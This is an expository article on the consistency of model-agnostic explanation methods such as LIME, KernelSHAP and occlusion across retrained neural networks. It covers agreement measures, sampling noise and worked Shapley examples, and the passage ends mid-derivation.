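# Do model-agnostic explanations stay consistent as deep learning models grow more complex?

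## What is a model-agnostic explanation, and when is it consistent?

A model-agnostic explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction using only the model's inputs and outputs. The method changes the input, records how the output changes, and reports which parts of the input mattered. Because it doesn't use the model's internals, the same method works on a decision tree, a small neural network or a very large one. An explanation is consistent if it stays the same when one trained model replaces another. Consistency matters in practice because developers often retrain and replace networks, and two networks with the same accuracy seldom compute the same function.

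### Trained networks and post hoc explanations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule. In a classifier, the last layer outputs a probability for each possible label. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds in labelled examples, measures the error (the loss) and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A network's architecture is the type and layout of its layers, and a deep network has many layers.

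Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer image classifier on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. Although that network is small by present standards, they already complained that the field had little insight into how such models work inside. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wrote that deep networks are hard to understand because they do not break up into parts that each mean something to a person. By then, some residual networks (ResNets, a common image architecture) had more than 200 layers.

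A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after training and leaves the network unchanged. The procedure explains a single prediction, usually with an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count in favour of the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

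Some methods compute such scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input or internal unit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of a class score over each feature map in the last convolutional layer of an image network, then uses the averages as weights to combine the maps into a coarse heat map. Neither method works on a model that outsiders can only query, such as a commercial system behind a web interface. Much of the best-known evidence on consistency comes from gradient methods, so it does not automatically apply to model-agnostic ones.

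### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) rests on the idea that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may be close to a straight line, or a flat plane, around any one point. Ribeiro and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the "super-pixels" of an image (connected patches of similar pixels).
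2. Make many altered copies by switching off random selections of parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches. Run the model $f$ on every copy $z$ and record the output $f(z)$.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original $x$: $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The width $\sigma$ sets how far "local" reaches.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ that minimises the weighted squared error $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts are present. Allow at most $K$ nonzero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation.

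In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network. Ribeiro and colleagues also described cases where the method fails. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no pattern of present and absent patches can express the reason. A linear fit also won't be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

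### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The user of LIME has to choose a distance, a width and a limit on the number of features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that such choices are heuristic and turned to cooperative game theory for a principled alternative. Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its members. In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) the features are the team and the prediction is the winnings. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values and the rest take values from some reference. With $M$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

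$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The difference on the right is what feature $i$ contributes when it is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orderings.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a case small enough to work by hand. The model outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The reference is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. With no features present the output is 0. With $x_1$ alone it is $\min(1, 0) = 0$, with $x_2$ alone it is $\min(0, 3) = 0$, and with both it is $\min(1, 3) = 1$. For two features each fraction in the formula equals ½, so

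$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = \tfrac12,$$

and $\phi_2$ comes out the same. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the prediction and the output at the reference, as Shapley values always do.

The number of subsets doubles with every feature, and 30 features already need more than a billion evaluations. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version that Lundberg and Lee proposed, turns the calculation into a regression like LIME's. It switches features on and off, records the outputs and fits a linear function, but a copy with $|z|$ features present gets the weight

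$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

With four features, this gives a weight of ¼ to copies with one or three features present and ⅛ to copies with two. Nearly empty copies thus count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives less weight to copies further from the original. The empty and complete copies have infinite weight, so the fit must match the model exactly at both. In the example above, the two single-feature copies each have output 0 and weight ½. The regression therefore minimises $\tfrac12\phi_1^2 + \tfrac12\phi_2^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, which again gives ½ for each feature. Lundberg and Lee proved that the two calculations agree whenever the regression covers every subset.

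In practice KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the possible feature combinations. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, allowed up to 1,024 combinations per explanation and filled in absent features from 100 rows of background data. How absent features are filled in matters as much as the sampling. By default KernelSHAP draws the missing values from the background without regard to the features still present, and so, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), assumes that features are independent. An altered copy of the input may then pair an age of twenty with thirty years of employment. Hwang and colleagues add that a different background distribution defines a different set of true Shapley values, so more sampling cannot remove the disagreement between analysts who chose different backgrounds. Other members of the SHAP family, such as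 Deep SHAP, use the network's internal structure and are not model-agnostic.

### Occlusion and counterfactuals

Occlusion is older and simpler. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A region's score is the drop in that probability when the square covers it. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" if a ball was still in view. The method runs the network once for every position of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM produced very similar maps with orders of magnitude less computation, which helps explain why image researchers so often use gradients.

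Because occlusion hides one region at a time, it can count a joint effect twice. In the two-number example, hiding either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the total is 2.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that LIME, SHAP, occlusion and more than twenty other methods belong to one family, because they all simulate removing features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they turn the effects into scores.

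A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000.

### Four comparisons that look alike

People who report that "the explanation changed" may mean any of four things.

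| What changes | What stays fixed | A test of consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same method runs a second time | Model, method, input | No |
| The training run | Architecture, training data, method, input | Yes |
| The architecture | Training data, method, input | Yes |
| The explanation method | Model, input | No |

An explanation method is consistent when its explanations of the same input agree across different trained models. Researchers commonly measure this agreement by top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scored features that two attributions have in common. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "numerical stability" for comparisons between repeated runs on one unchanged model, "solution diversity" for comparisons between models, and "the disagreement problem" for comparisons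 between methods.

Numerical stability can fail badly even when the model and input stay the same. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a loan refused by an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, on the German Credit dataset. One SHAP run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. Someone who had retrained the network between the two runs would probably have attributed the difference to the retraining.

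Practitioners also often find that explanation methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict.

The two-number example can show how disagreement differs from inconsistency because it involves no sampling and so no noise. The first model outputs $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and a second model outputs $x_1$. Both output 0 at the reference $(0, 0)$ and 1 at the input $(1, 3)$.

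| Method | Scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the model is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | Scores when the model is $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ the three methods give different answers, and Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between the Shapley result and their own "somewhat subjective". Inconsistency appears along the rows. Occlusion and Shapley values change when the second model replaces the first, because both methods query the point $(1, 0)$, where one model outputs 0 and the other 1. Integrated Gradients does not change, because $x_1$ is always the smaller number on the straight line from the reference to the input, so the two models coincide there. Model-agnostic methods depend on how a model responds to altered inputs, including some that no one would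 ever submit, and two models that agree on the real data may differ on those inputs.

Consistency is also different from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model depends on. A method that named income as the main reason for every decision of every model would be perfectly consistent but worthless. The Shapley values in the table are inconsistent, even though each pair correctly describes its own model.

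The SHAP literature adds to the confusion by using "consistent" in another sense. Lundberg and Lee call a method consistent if a feature's score is no lower in one model than in another whenever the feature adds at least as much to the first model's output, whatever other features are present. In the table, $x_1$ adds at least as much in the model that outputs $x_1$ as in $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Its Shapley values, 1 in the former and ½ in the latter, therefore satisfy this axiom even though they differ.

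### Equally good models and the randomness of training

Two models may predict equally well and still rely on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film of 1950, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon \,\},$$

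that is, all models $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss $L$ on data $Z$ exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a margin $\epsilon$. Other works, among them *Can we Agree?* (2023), use the best model in the class as the reference and measure the loss on the training data. The margin is a matter of judgement. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends one small enough that the extra loss has little or no practical significance, and within that limit as large as possible.

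No one can list every member of this set for a neural network, so experimenters sample it by training repeatedly. Müller and colleagues, for example, trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and kept those within 5% of the best one's accuracy.

What makes the repeated runs differ is chance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources:

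- the random starting weights;
- the order in which the training examples arrive;
- data augmentation, such as random crops and flips of images;
- random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off units at random during training;
- low-level operations on graphics processors, whose results vary very slightly from run to run.

A random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, controls every item except the last. Summers and Dinneen trained 14-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 runs for each source. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a percentage point. Yet any two runs gave different labels to between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images, whichever source they tested. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent had nearly the same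 effect. Fixing the seed may not be enough to make runs identical. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that runs on ordinary processors were identical once the training algorithm contained no randomness, but on graphics processors the weights diverged within 100 steps.

Later work has found the same kind of variation in newer architectures. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of language models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments on image classifiers and time-series forecasters with 100 seeds each, and found that larger models were not systematically steadier. Both studies measured performance, and individual predictions can vary considerably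 even when accuracy is steady, as the CIFAR-10 figures show.

### Why people expect explanations to stay the same

Auditors examine one trained model but want findings that still hold for later versions. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier (a support vector machine, not a deep network) that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. Because the fault was in the data, the next model would probably inherit it, and an explanation that highlighted other words after retraining would make the fault easy to miss.

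Sometimes an auditor cannot examine the model at all. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how far COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, depends on race and sex. They studied a class of substitute models that predict COMPAS scores well, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This inference holds only if at least one substitute in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. An auditor with a single substitute could not tell whether it met that condition.

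Scientists need consistent explanations for a different reason. They train a network on measurements and read its explanations as hypotheses about whatever produced the data, which Müller and colleagues describe as using machine learning as an "epistemic tool". If retraining with a different random seed yields a different list of important variables, the first list may have described the network more than the process that produced the data.

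Wachter and colleagues name three purposes of an explanation for the people affected by a decision: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result in future. They tie the third purpose to the current decision-making model. An applicant who spends a year paying off debts because of an explanation may well find that the lender has replaced that model by then.

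## How can a change in the model be told apart from noise in the explanation?

When a retrained network gets a different explanation, the cause may be the new network or the explanation method. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so part of the difference would have appeared even without retraining. To separate these causes, we need a measure of the distance between two attributions and an estimate of that distance between runs of the method on one unchanged model.

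### Measures of agreement

Suppose a lender's network refuses an applicant, and an explanation of the refusal assigns five features the scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). After the network is retrained, the same applicant's scores are (0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). The top two features have swapped places, and the other three are unchanged.

| Measure | What it compares | Value here |
|---|---|---|
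| Top-1 overlap | The single highest-scored feature | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | The two highest-scored features, in any order | 1 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | Top features that hold the same position in both lists | 0 |
| Sign agreement, top 2 | Shared top features that push the prediction the same way | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | The ranks of all five features | 0.9 |
| Euclidean distance | The scores themselves | 0.14 |

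These explanations are identical if measured only by top-2 overlap, but the main reason given to an applicant differs between the networks.

Krishna and colleagues derived six measures, including top-k overlap, from what practitioners said they look at, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later adopted all six. Sign agreement is stricter than top-k overlap. Researchers often rank features by absolute value. If the second network had scored the first feature at −0.40, top-2 overlap would therefore still be 1, but sign agreement would drop to ½ because that feature would count in the opposite direction.

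Spearman correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

In the example, two features each move by one place, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Swapping the two least important features would also give 0.9. So in a photograph with thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant, the arbitrary order of the irrelevant pixels can lower the correlation.

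Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, here $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.14$. It depends on the scale of the scores. If the second network had given every feature half its original score, the ranking would be unchanged, but the distance would be 0.27, almost double the distance for the swap. When Müller and colleagues compared retrained networks, the overlap and Euclidean measures seldom matched, and which showed larger differences varied with the dataset and the explanation method.

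For heat maps, the usual counterpart of top-k overlap is intersection over union. The researcher keeps only the highest-scored regions of each map, then divides the area they share by the area that either covers. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applied it to the most positive LIME coefficients of image classifiers. For ranked lists, the same formula is called Jaccard similarity, and it gives lower numbers than top-k overlap. Two top-3 lists that share two features have an overlap of ⅔ but a Jaccard similarity of ½, because they contain four different features in total. Some image researchers prefer the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

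An overlap figure means little without the level expected by chance. If two attributions ranked $M$ features at random, each feature in the first top-k list would have a probability of $k/M$ of appearing in the second, so the expected overlap is $k/M$. Müller and colleagues compared the top 4 of 16 features on one dataset and the top 8 of 30 on another, which gives chance levels of 25% and 27%. A top-3 overlap of 40% is barely above the chance level of 37.5% with eight features, but far above the chance level of about 1% with 278.

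Agreement above chance is also easy to reach, since any two competent models will probably share some obviously important features. Hwang and colleagues used a more demanding reference, the Mallows model, which generates altered copies of one shared ranking. Each pair of features that a copy puts in a different order from the shared ranking multiplies that copy's probability by a factor $q$ between 0 and 1. They set $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5, partly because 0.4 matched the variation they had observed, so this reference is more useful for comparison than as an independent test.

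### Separability

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, took another route. They considered ordinary similarity measures, such as cosine similarity, too blunt for small but important changes. Instead they trained a classifier to guess which of two models an attribution came from. The procedure has four steps:

1. Explain the same test inputs with models $a$ and $b$, which differ only in how the training run went.
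2. Label each attribution with its model and train a logistic regression to predict the label.
3. Record the accuracy $M_{(a,b)}$. An accuracy of 0.5 is guesswork, and 1 means that the classifier can always tell the models apart.
4. Rescale the accuracy and average over all $\alpha$ pairs of models:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\bigr|.$$

The consistency $C$ is 1 minus twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 0.5. A value of 1 is supposed to mean perfect agreement and 0 complete disagreement. In one test, on small convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits, the classifier was right about 97.5% of the time, so $C$ was about 0.05.

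Nearly identical explanations can also produce that number. Suppose the lender's first network gives the fifth feature a score of 0.05 for every applicant, and the second gives it 0.06. The other four scores vary from applicant to applicant, never fall below 0.10, and are the same for both networks. The rankings then match for every applicant, and the Euclidean distance is always 0.01. But a classifier with a threshold at 0.055 on the fifth feature can always tell which network an explanation came from, so $C$ is 0, just as it would be if the networks' reasons were completely different.

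Separability can also miss differences between explanations. Suppose that for half of the applicants the first network's attributions are (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) and the second's are (0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05), while for the other half the two sets of values are exchanged. Both networks then produce the same collection of attributions, so no classifier can do better than guess which network an attribution came from, and $C$ is 1. Yet the main reason for the refusal differs between the networks for every applicant. Separability misses this because it compares the two collections as wholes, whereas top-k overlap, Spearman correlation and Euclidean distance compare the two explanations of each input.

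$C$ also depends on the number of features, because Watson and colleagues scored the classifier by its average training accuracy over ten-fold cross-validation. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can usually fit any labelling of its training data, so training accuracy tends to rise, and $C$ to fall, as images get larger. A low $C$ shows that the models' attributions differ systematically, but a reader needs a rank or overlap measure to judge whether anyone would notice the difference.

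### Running the same explanation twice

LIME's numerical stability can be poor, meaning that its explanation can change when it is rerun on the same prediction. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that repeated LIME runs on a single prediction of a random forest with 500 trees selected different features, and even the top three came in different orders. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) instead uses "stability" to mean whether an explanation survives tiny changes to the input.

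Müller and colleagues measured this variation on many neural networks at once. The networks were small: 20 text classifiers that read news items in both directions with 128 units each way, and between 51 and 100 networks with 8 to 48 hidden units on each of three tabular datasets. For each network they explained every test input ten times, computed the Euclidean distance between each pair of the ten attributions, and averaged the results. They then repeated the exercise with five different sample sizes. KernelSHAP gave these average distances on the tabular data:

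| Dataset | Features | 25 samples | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry Bean | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The networks output probabilities, so the scores of one attribution should add up to a number between −1 and 1. A distance of 82,800 means the calculation failed. On the news items, which average 43 words, it failed even with 100 samples, and with 300 samples the distance between two runs still averaged 0.95. Captum, the software library that Müller and colleagues used, took 25 samples for KernelSHAP by default.

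The breakdown comes from KernelSHAP's regression, which has one unknown coefficient per feature. Suppose three features have scores that must add up to 1, and both random samples contain only the first feature, with an output of 0.5. The first score must then be 0.5 and the other two must add up to 0.5, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1000.5, −1000) both fit perfectly. With $M$ features, the regression needs at least $M-1$ samples that are not redundant, so 25 samples cannot determine 30 scores. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the solution in terms of the inverse of an $M \times M$ matrix estimated from the samples. With too few samples, that matrix has no inverse, or one with very large entries. Fifty samples can in principle determine 34 scores, but random draws contain duplicates and near-duplicates, which probably explains the 1,810 in the table.

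LIME never broke down in this experiment. Its average distance on Breast Cancer was 0.051 with 25 samples and 0.022 with 125. LIME limits or penalises its coefficients, which probably prevents such breakdowns. This also shrinks the scores, so LIME's distances are not directly comparable with KernelSHAP's.

Once there are enough samples, adding more reduces the noise slowly. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from census data 250 times and found that nearly all of KernelSHAP's error was variance (scatter between runs) rather than bias. The variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They could not prove this rate for the standard version of KernelSHAP, but *Shapley Values* (2025) has since confirmed it. LIME behaved similarly in Müller and colleagues' experiment, where going from 25 to 100 samples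 cut its distance on Breast Cancer from 0.051 to 0.024.

*S-LIME* notes that users can hardly know in advance how many samples will be enough. For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee proposed sampling until the largest standard deviation of any score is below, say, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest scores. The square-root rule can be used to estimate how many samples this will take. If the largest standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 1,000 samples, it must shrink fivefold, which takes about 25,000 samples in total. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, uses a version of Covert and Lee's stopping rule.

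The sample size needed for a stable explanation can differ between networks. Müller and colleagues reported that LIME explanations settled at 100 samples for 18 of the 20 text classifiers, but at 50 for one and 300 for another. For KernelSHAP, networks trained on the same data never differed by more than one level on the scale of sample sizes, for example 75 against 100. The largest difference, a factor of twelve, came from Integrated Gradients, which is neither random nor model-agnostic. Its explanations settled with 25 steps along the path from the baseline for one text classifier, but only with 300 for two others.

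### Repeated runs on larger image networks

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested LIME on two standard image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, with 1,735 photographs that both networks labelled correctly. They split each photograph into about 50 super-pixels, made one LIME map with random seed 0 and compared it with the maps from four other seeds. The average similarity (SSIM) was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50, although only the seed had changed. The averages were 0.71 and 0.67 for versions of the two networks trained to resist small malicious changes in pixels. Raising the number of altered copies of each photograph from 500 to 1,000 also changed the maps.

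The same maps looked much more alike when Bansal and colleagues compared edge directions. They attribute this to the super-pixels, whose outlines appear in every LIME map of a photograph regardless of the scores inside them. A study that measures agreement only by visual pattern may therefore find high consistency that comes from the segmentation.

Occlusion with a sliding square involves no random sampling, so two runs with the same settings on the same network give the same map. But changing the width of the square by one pixel lowered the average SSIM between maps to 0.92 for GoogLeNet and 0.96 for ResNet-50. With squares from 5 to 53 pixels wide, the averages were 0.62 and 0.82. Anyone who compares two networks by occlusion therefore has to use the same square for both.

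### Which source of variation is larger?

Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured both sources of variation on the same data. In one set of runs, they retrained the model with different random seeds and held the SHAP settings fixed. In the other, they kept one trained model and drew new background rows, which KernelSHAP uses to fill in absent features. Their models ranged from decision trees to FT-Transformers with two or three blocks, all small by present standards.

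Whether retraining the model or re-running SHAP changed the explanations more depended on the dataset. Retraining generally changed them more on German Credit and Diabetes, with 988 and 392 people, which fits the idea that chance affects a model more when training data is scarce. Re-running SHAP changed them more on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, each with about 45,000 people.

Noise changed even the top-ranked feature. Between two SHAP runs on the same unchanged FT-Transformer, the top feature differed in 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes, but in 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit. That dataset has only ten features, and KernelSHAP evaluated all 1,024 combinations of them, so a shortage of combinations cannot be the cause. Increasing the background data from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of comparisons with different top-3 sets from 49% to 19%.

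Euclidean distance was a poor indicator of changes in the top features. With at least 100 background rows, it almost never exceeded the random reference that Hwang and colleagues set for it, even where those features kept changing. When several features have nearly equal scores, a very small shift in the scores can reorder them.

A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation either. The FT-Transformer gave the refused German Credit applicant from the earlier example a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Yet no two of the five runs produced the same top three features, and the feature for existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. That applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of five runs.

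Low noise does not guarantee an accurate result. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with a summary made of cluster centres, repeated runs became nearly identical. But on Give Me Some Credit, their top-3 sets differed from those computed with the full training data in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of model. For the decision tree, the sets differed in 89% of cases with the summary and 6% with random rows. The summary changed the quantity SHAP was estimating, and every run had the same error.

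### Why more features demand more samples

Each additional feature adds an unknown to the regression, so the minimum number of samples grows with the number of features. The typical gap between neighbouring scores also tends to shrink when a prediction is split among more features, so an error too small to reorder a short list can reorder a long one. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) gives the example of a boosted-tree model with 100 features, for which LIME's explanations were uninformative.

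Hwang and colleagues tested two small neural networks on Arrhythmia, a medical dataset with 278 features. When they repeated the explanation on an unchanged network using 1,024 sampled combinations, the set of top three features differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons between runs. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of comparisons, less often than on Give Me Some Credit under the same random sampling, so the variation doesn't depend only on the number of features.

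According to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), the widely used shap package evaluates $2M + 2048$ combinations for $M$ features by default, or 2,108 for 30 features and 4,048 for 1,000. Explaining a 224 by 224 photograph pixel by pixel would need 102,400, which is one reason researchers group pixels into super-pixels. According to the paper, the default is more than enough for the estimates to follow a bell curve around their true values. The estimates can still vary widely, however, and the default does not reduce noise from the background rows.

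Every sample also requires a query to the model. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that these queries take up most of LIME's running time, so the most effective way to speed LIME up is to make fewer of them, but this increases variation between runs. This tradeoff can confound tests of whether consistency declines as networks grow. A larger network takes more computing time per query, so an experimenter who allows the same computing time for a small and a large network will draw fewer samples for the large one, and may find its explanations less consistent for that reason alone.

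### Reporting the noise floor

The distance between repeated runs on one unchanged model is the noise floor of a consistency study. For Euclidean distance it can be subtracted. Let $a$ and $b$ be the exact attributions of two networks, and let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the sampling errors of one run on each. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (a+\varepsilon_1) - (b+\varepsilon_2) \rVert^2 = \lVert a-b \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon_1\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon_2\rVert^2.$$

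Two runs on the first network have an expected squared distance of $2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_1\rVert^2$, and likewise for the second, so the average of the two equals the last two terms. Suppose the root-mean-square distance is 0.50 between the networks and 0.30 between repeated runs on the same network. The networks' exact attributions are then $\sqrt{0.50^2 - 0.30^2} = 0.40$ apart. If the distance between the networks were 0.31, they would be only 0.08 apart. The noise has to be measured on both networks, because it can differ between them.

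Top-k overlap doesn't allow this kind of subtraction, so the overlap between models has to be reported alongside the overlap between repeated runs on the same model. If a model's third and fourth features are exactly tied in importance, each run picks one of them at random, and two runs on that model have an average top-3 overlap of 5/6. An average overlap of 5/6 between that model and a retrained one would therefore not be evidence that retraining had changed anything.

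If both models are explained with the same random samples, identical models would get identical explanations, but the comparison depends on one draw, and another draw might rank the features differently. Setting a seed may also fail to reproduce the samples. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting for KernelSHAP's combinations had no effect when the method sampled only some of them.

Watson and colleagues compared networks with themselves and found a distance of exactly zero on every measure, so their consistency figures include no estimate of noise between runs. Their separability measure would need one. For a linear model, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. Drawing new background rows therefore shifts that feature's score by the same amount for every input, and a classifier can detect this constant offset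 even though the model has not changed.

Müller and colleagues measured the noise and used the result to choose 300 samples for their comparison of networks. At that setting, the KernelSHAP scores of the text classifiers still differed by 0.95 between runs, so the KernelSHAP distances between those classifiers should be compared with that figure. Repeated runs are also slow. For Hwang and colleagues, one run explaining the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics card, and five runs took five times as long.

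## Why can equally accurate models get different explanations?

A model-agnostic explanation depends only on the model's outputs for the inputs that the method queries. Two models that return the same outputs for those inputs therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if one has ten layers and the other a thousand. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, showed that this holds for every feature-removal method. However, some post hoc methods that pass scores backwards through the layers can give different results for two networks that compute the same function.

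An exact explanation can therefore change only if the model's output changes on at least one queried input. Most queried inputs are altered copies that aren't in the data, so the model's accuracy doesn't depend on them.

### How far can a score move?

A Shapley value is a weighted sum of outputs, and the weights depend only on the number of features. Shapley values are therefore linear in the model. For two models $f$ and $g$,

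$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g) = \phi_i(f - g),$$

so the difference between two explanations is the explanation of the difference. The two-number example can confirm this. The reference is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$.

| Features present | Output of $x_1$ | Output of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

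The last column has Shapley values of $\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(0-0) = \tfrac12$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(0-1) = -\tfrac12$ for $x_2$. Subtracting the second model's explanation (½, ½) from the first model's (1, 0) gives the same two values. The models disagree on one of the four queried inputs, and this disagreement moves half a point of credit from one feature to the other.

If the outputs of two models differ by at most $e$ on every queried input, their scores for feature $i$ differ by at most $2e$. In the formula for the score, the outputs with $i$ present have positive weights that add up to 1, and the outputs without it have negative weights that add up to −1, so each group can shift the score by at most $e$. Lin and colleagues derived the same factor of 2 for occlusion.

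If $e$ is 0.02, no score moves by more than 0.04, and a gap above 0.08 between two features guarantees their order. This rule is safe but twice as strict as it needs to be. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr).$$

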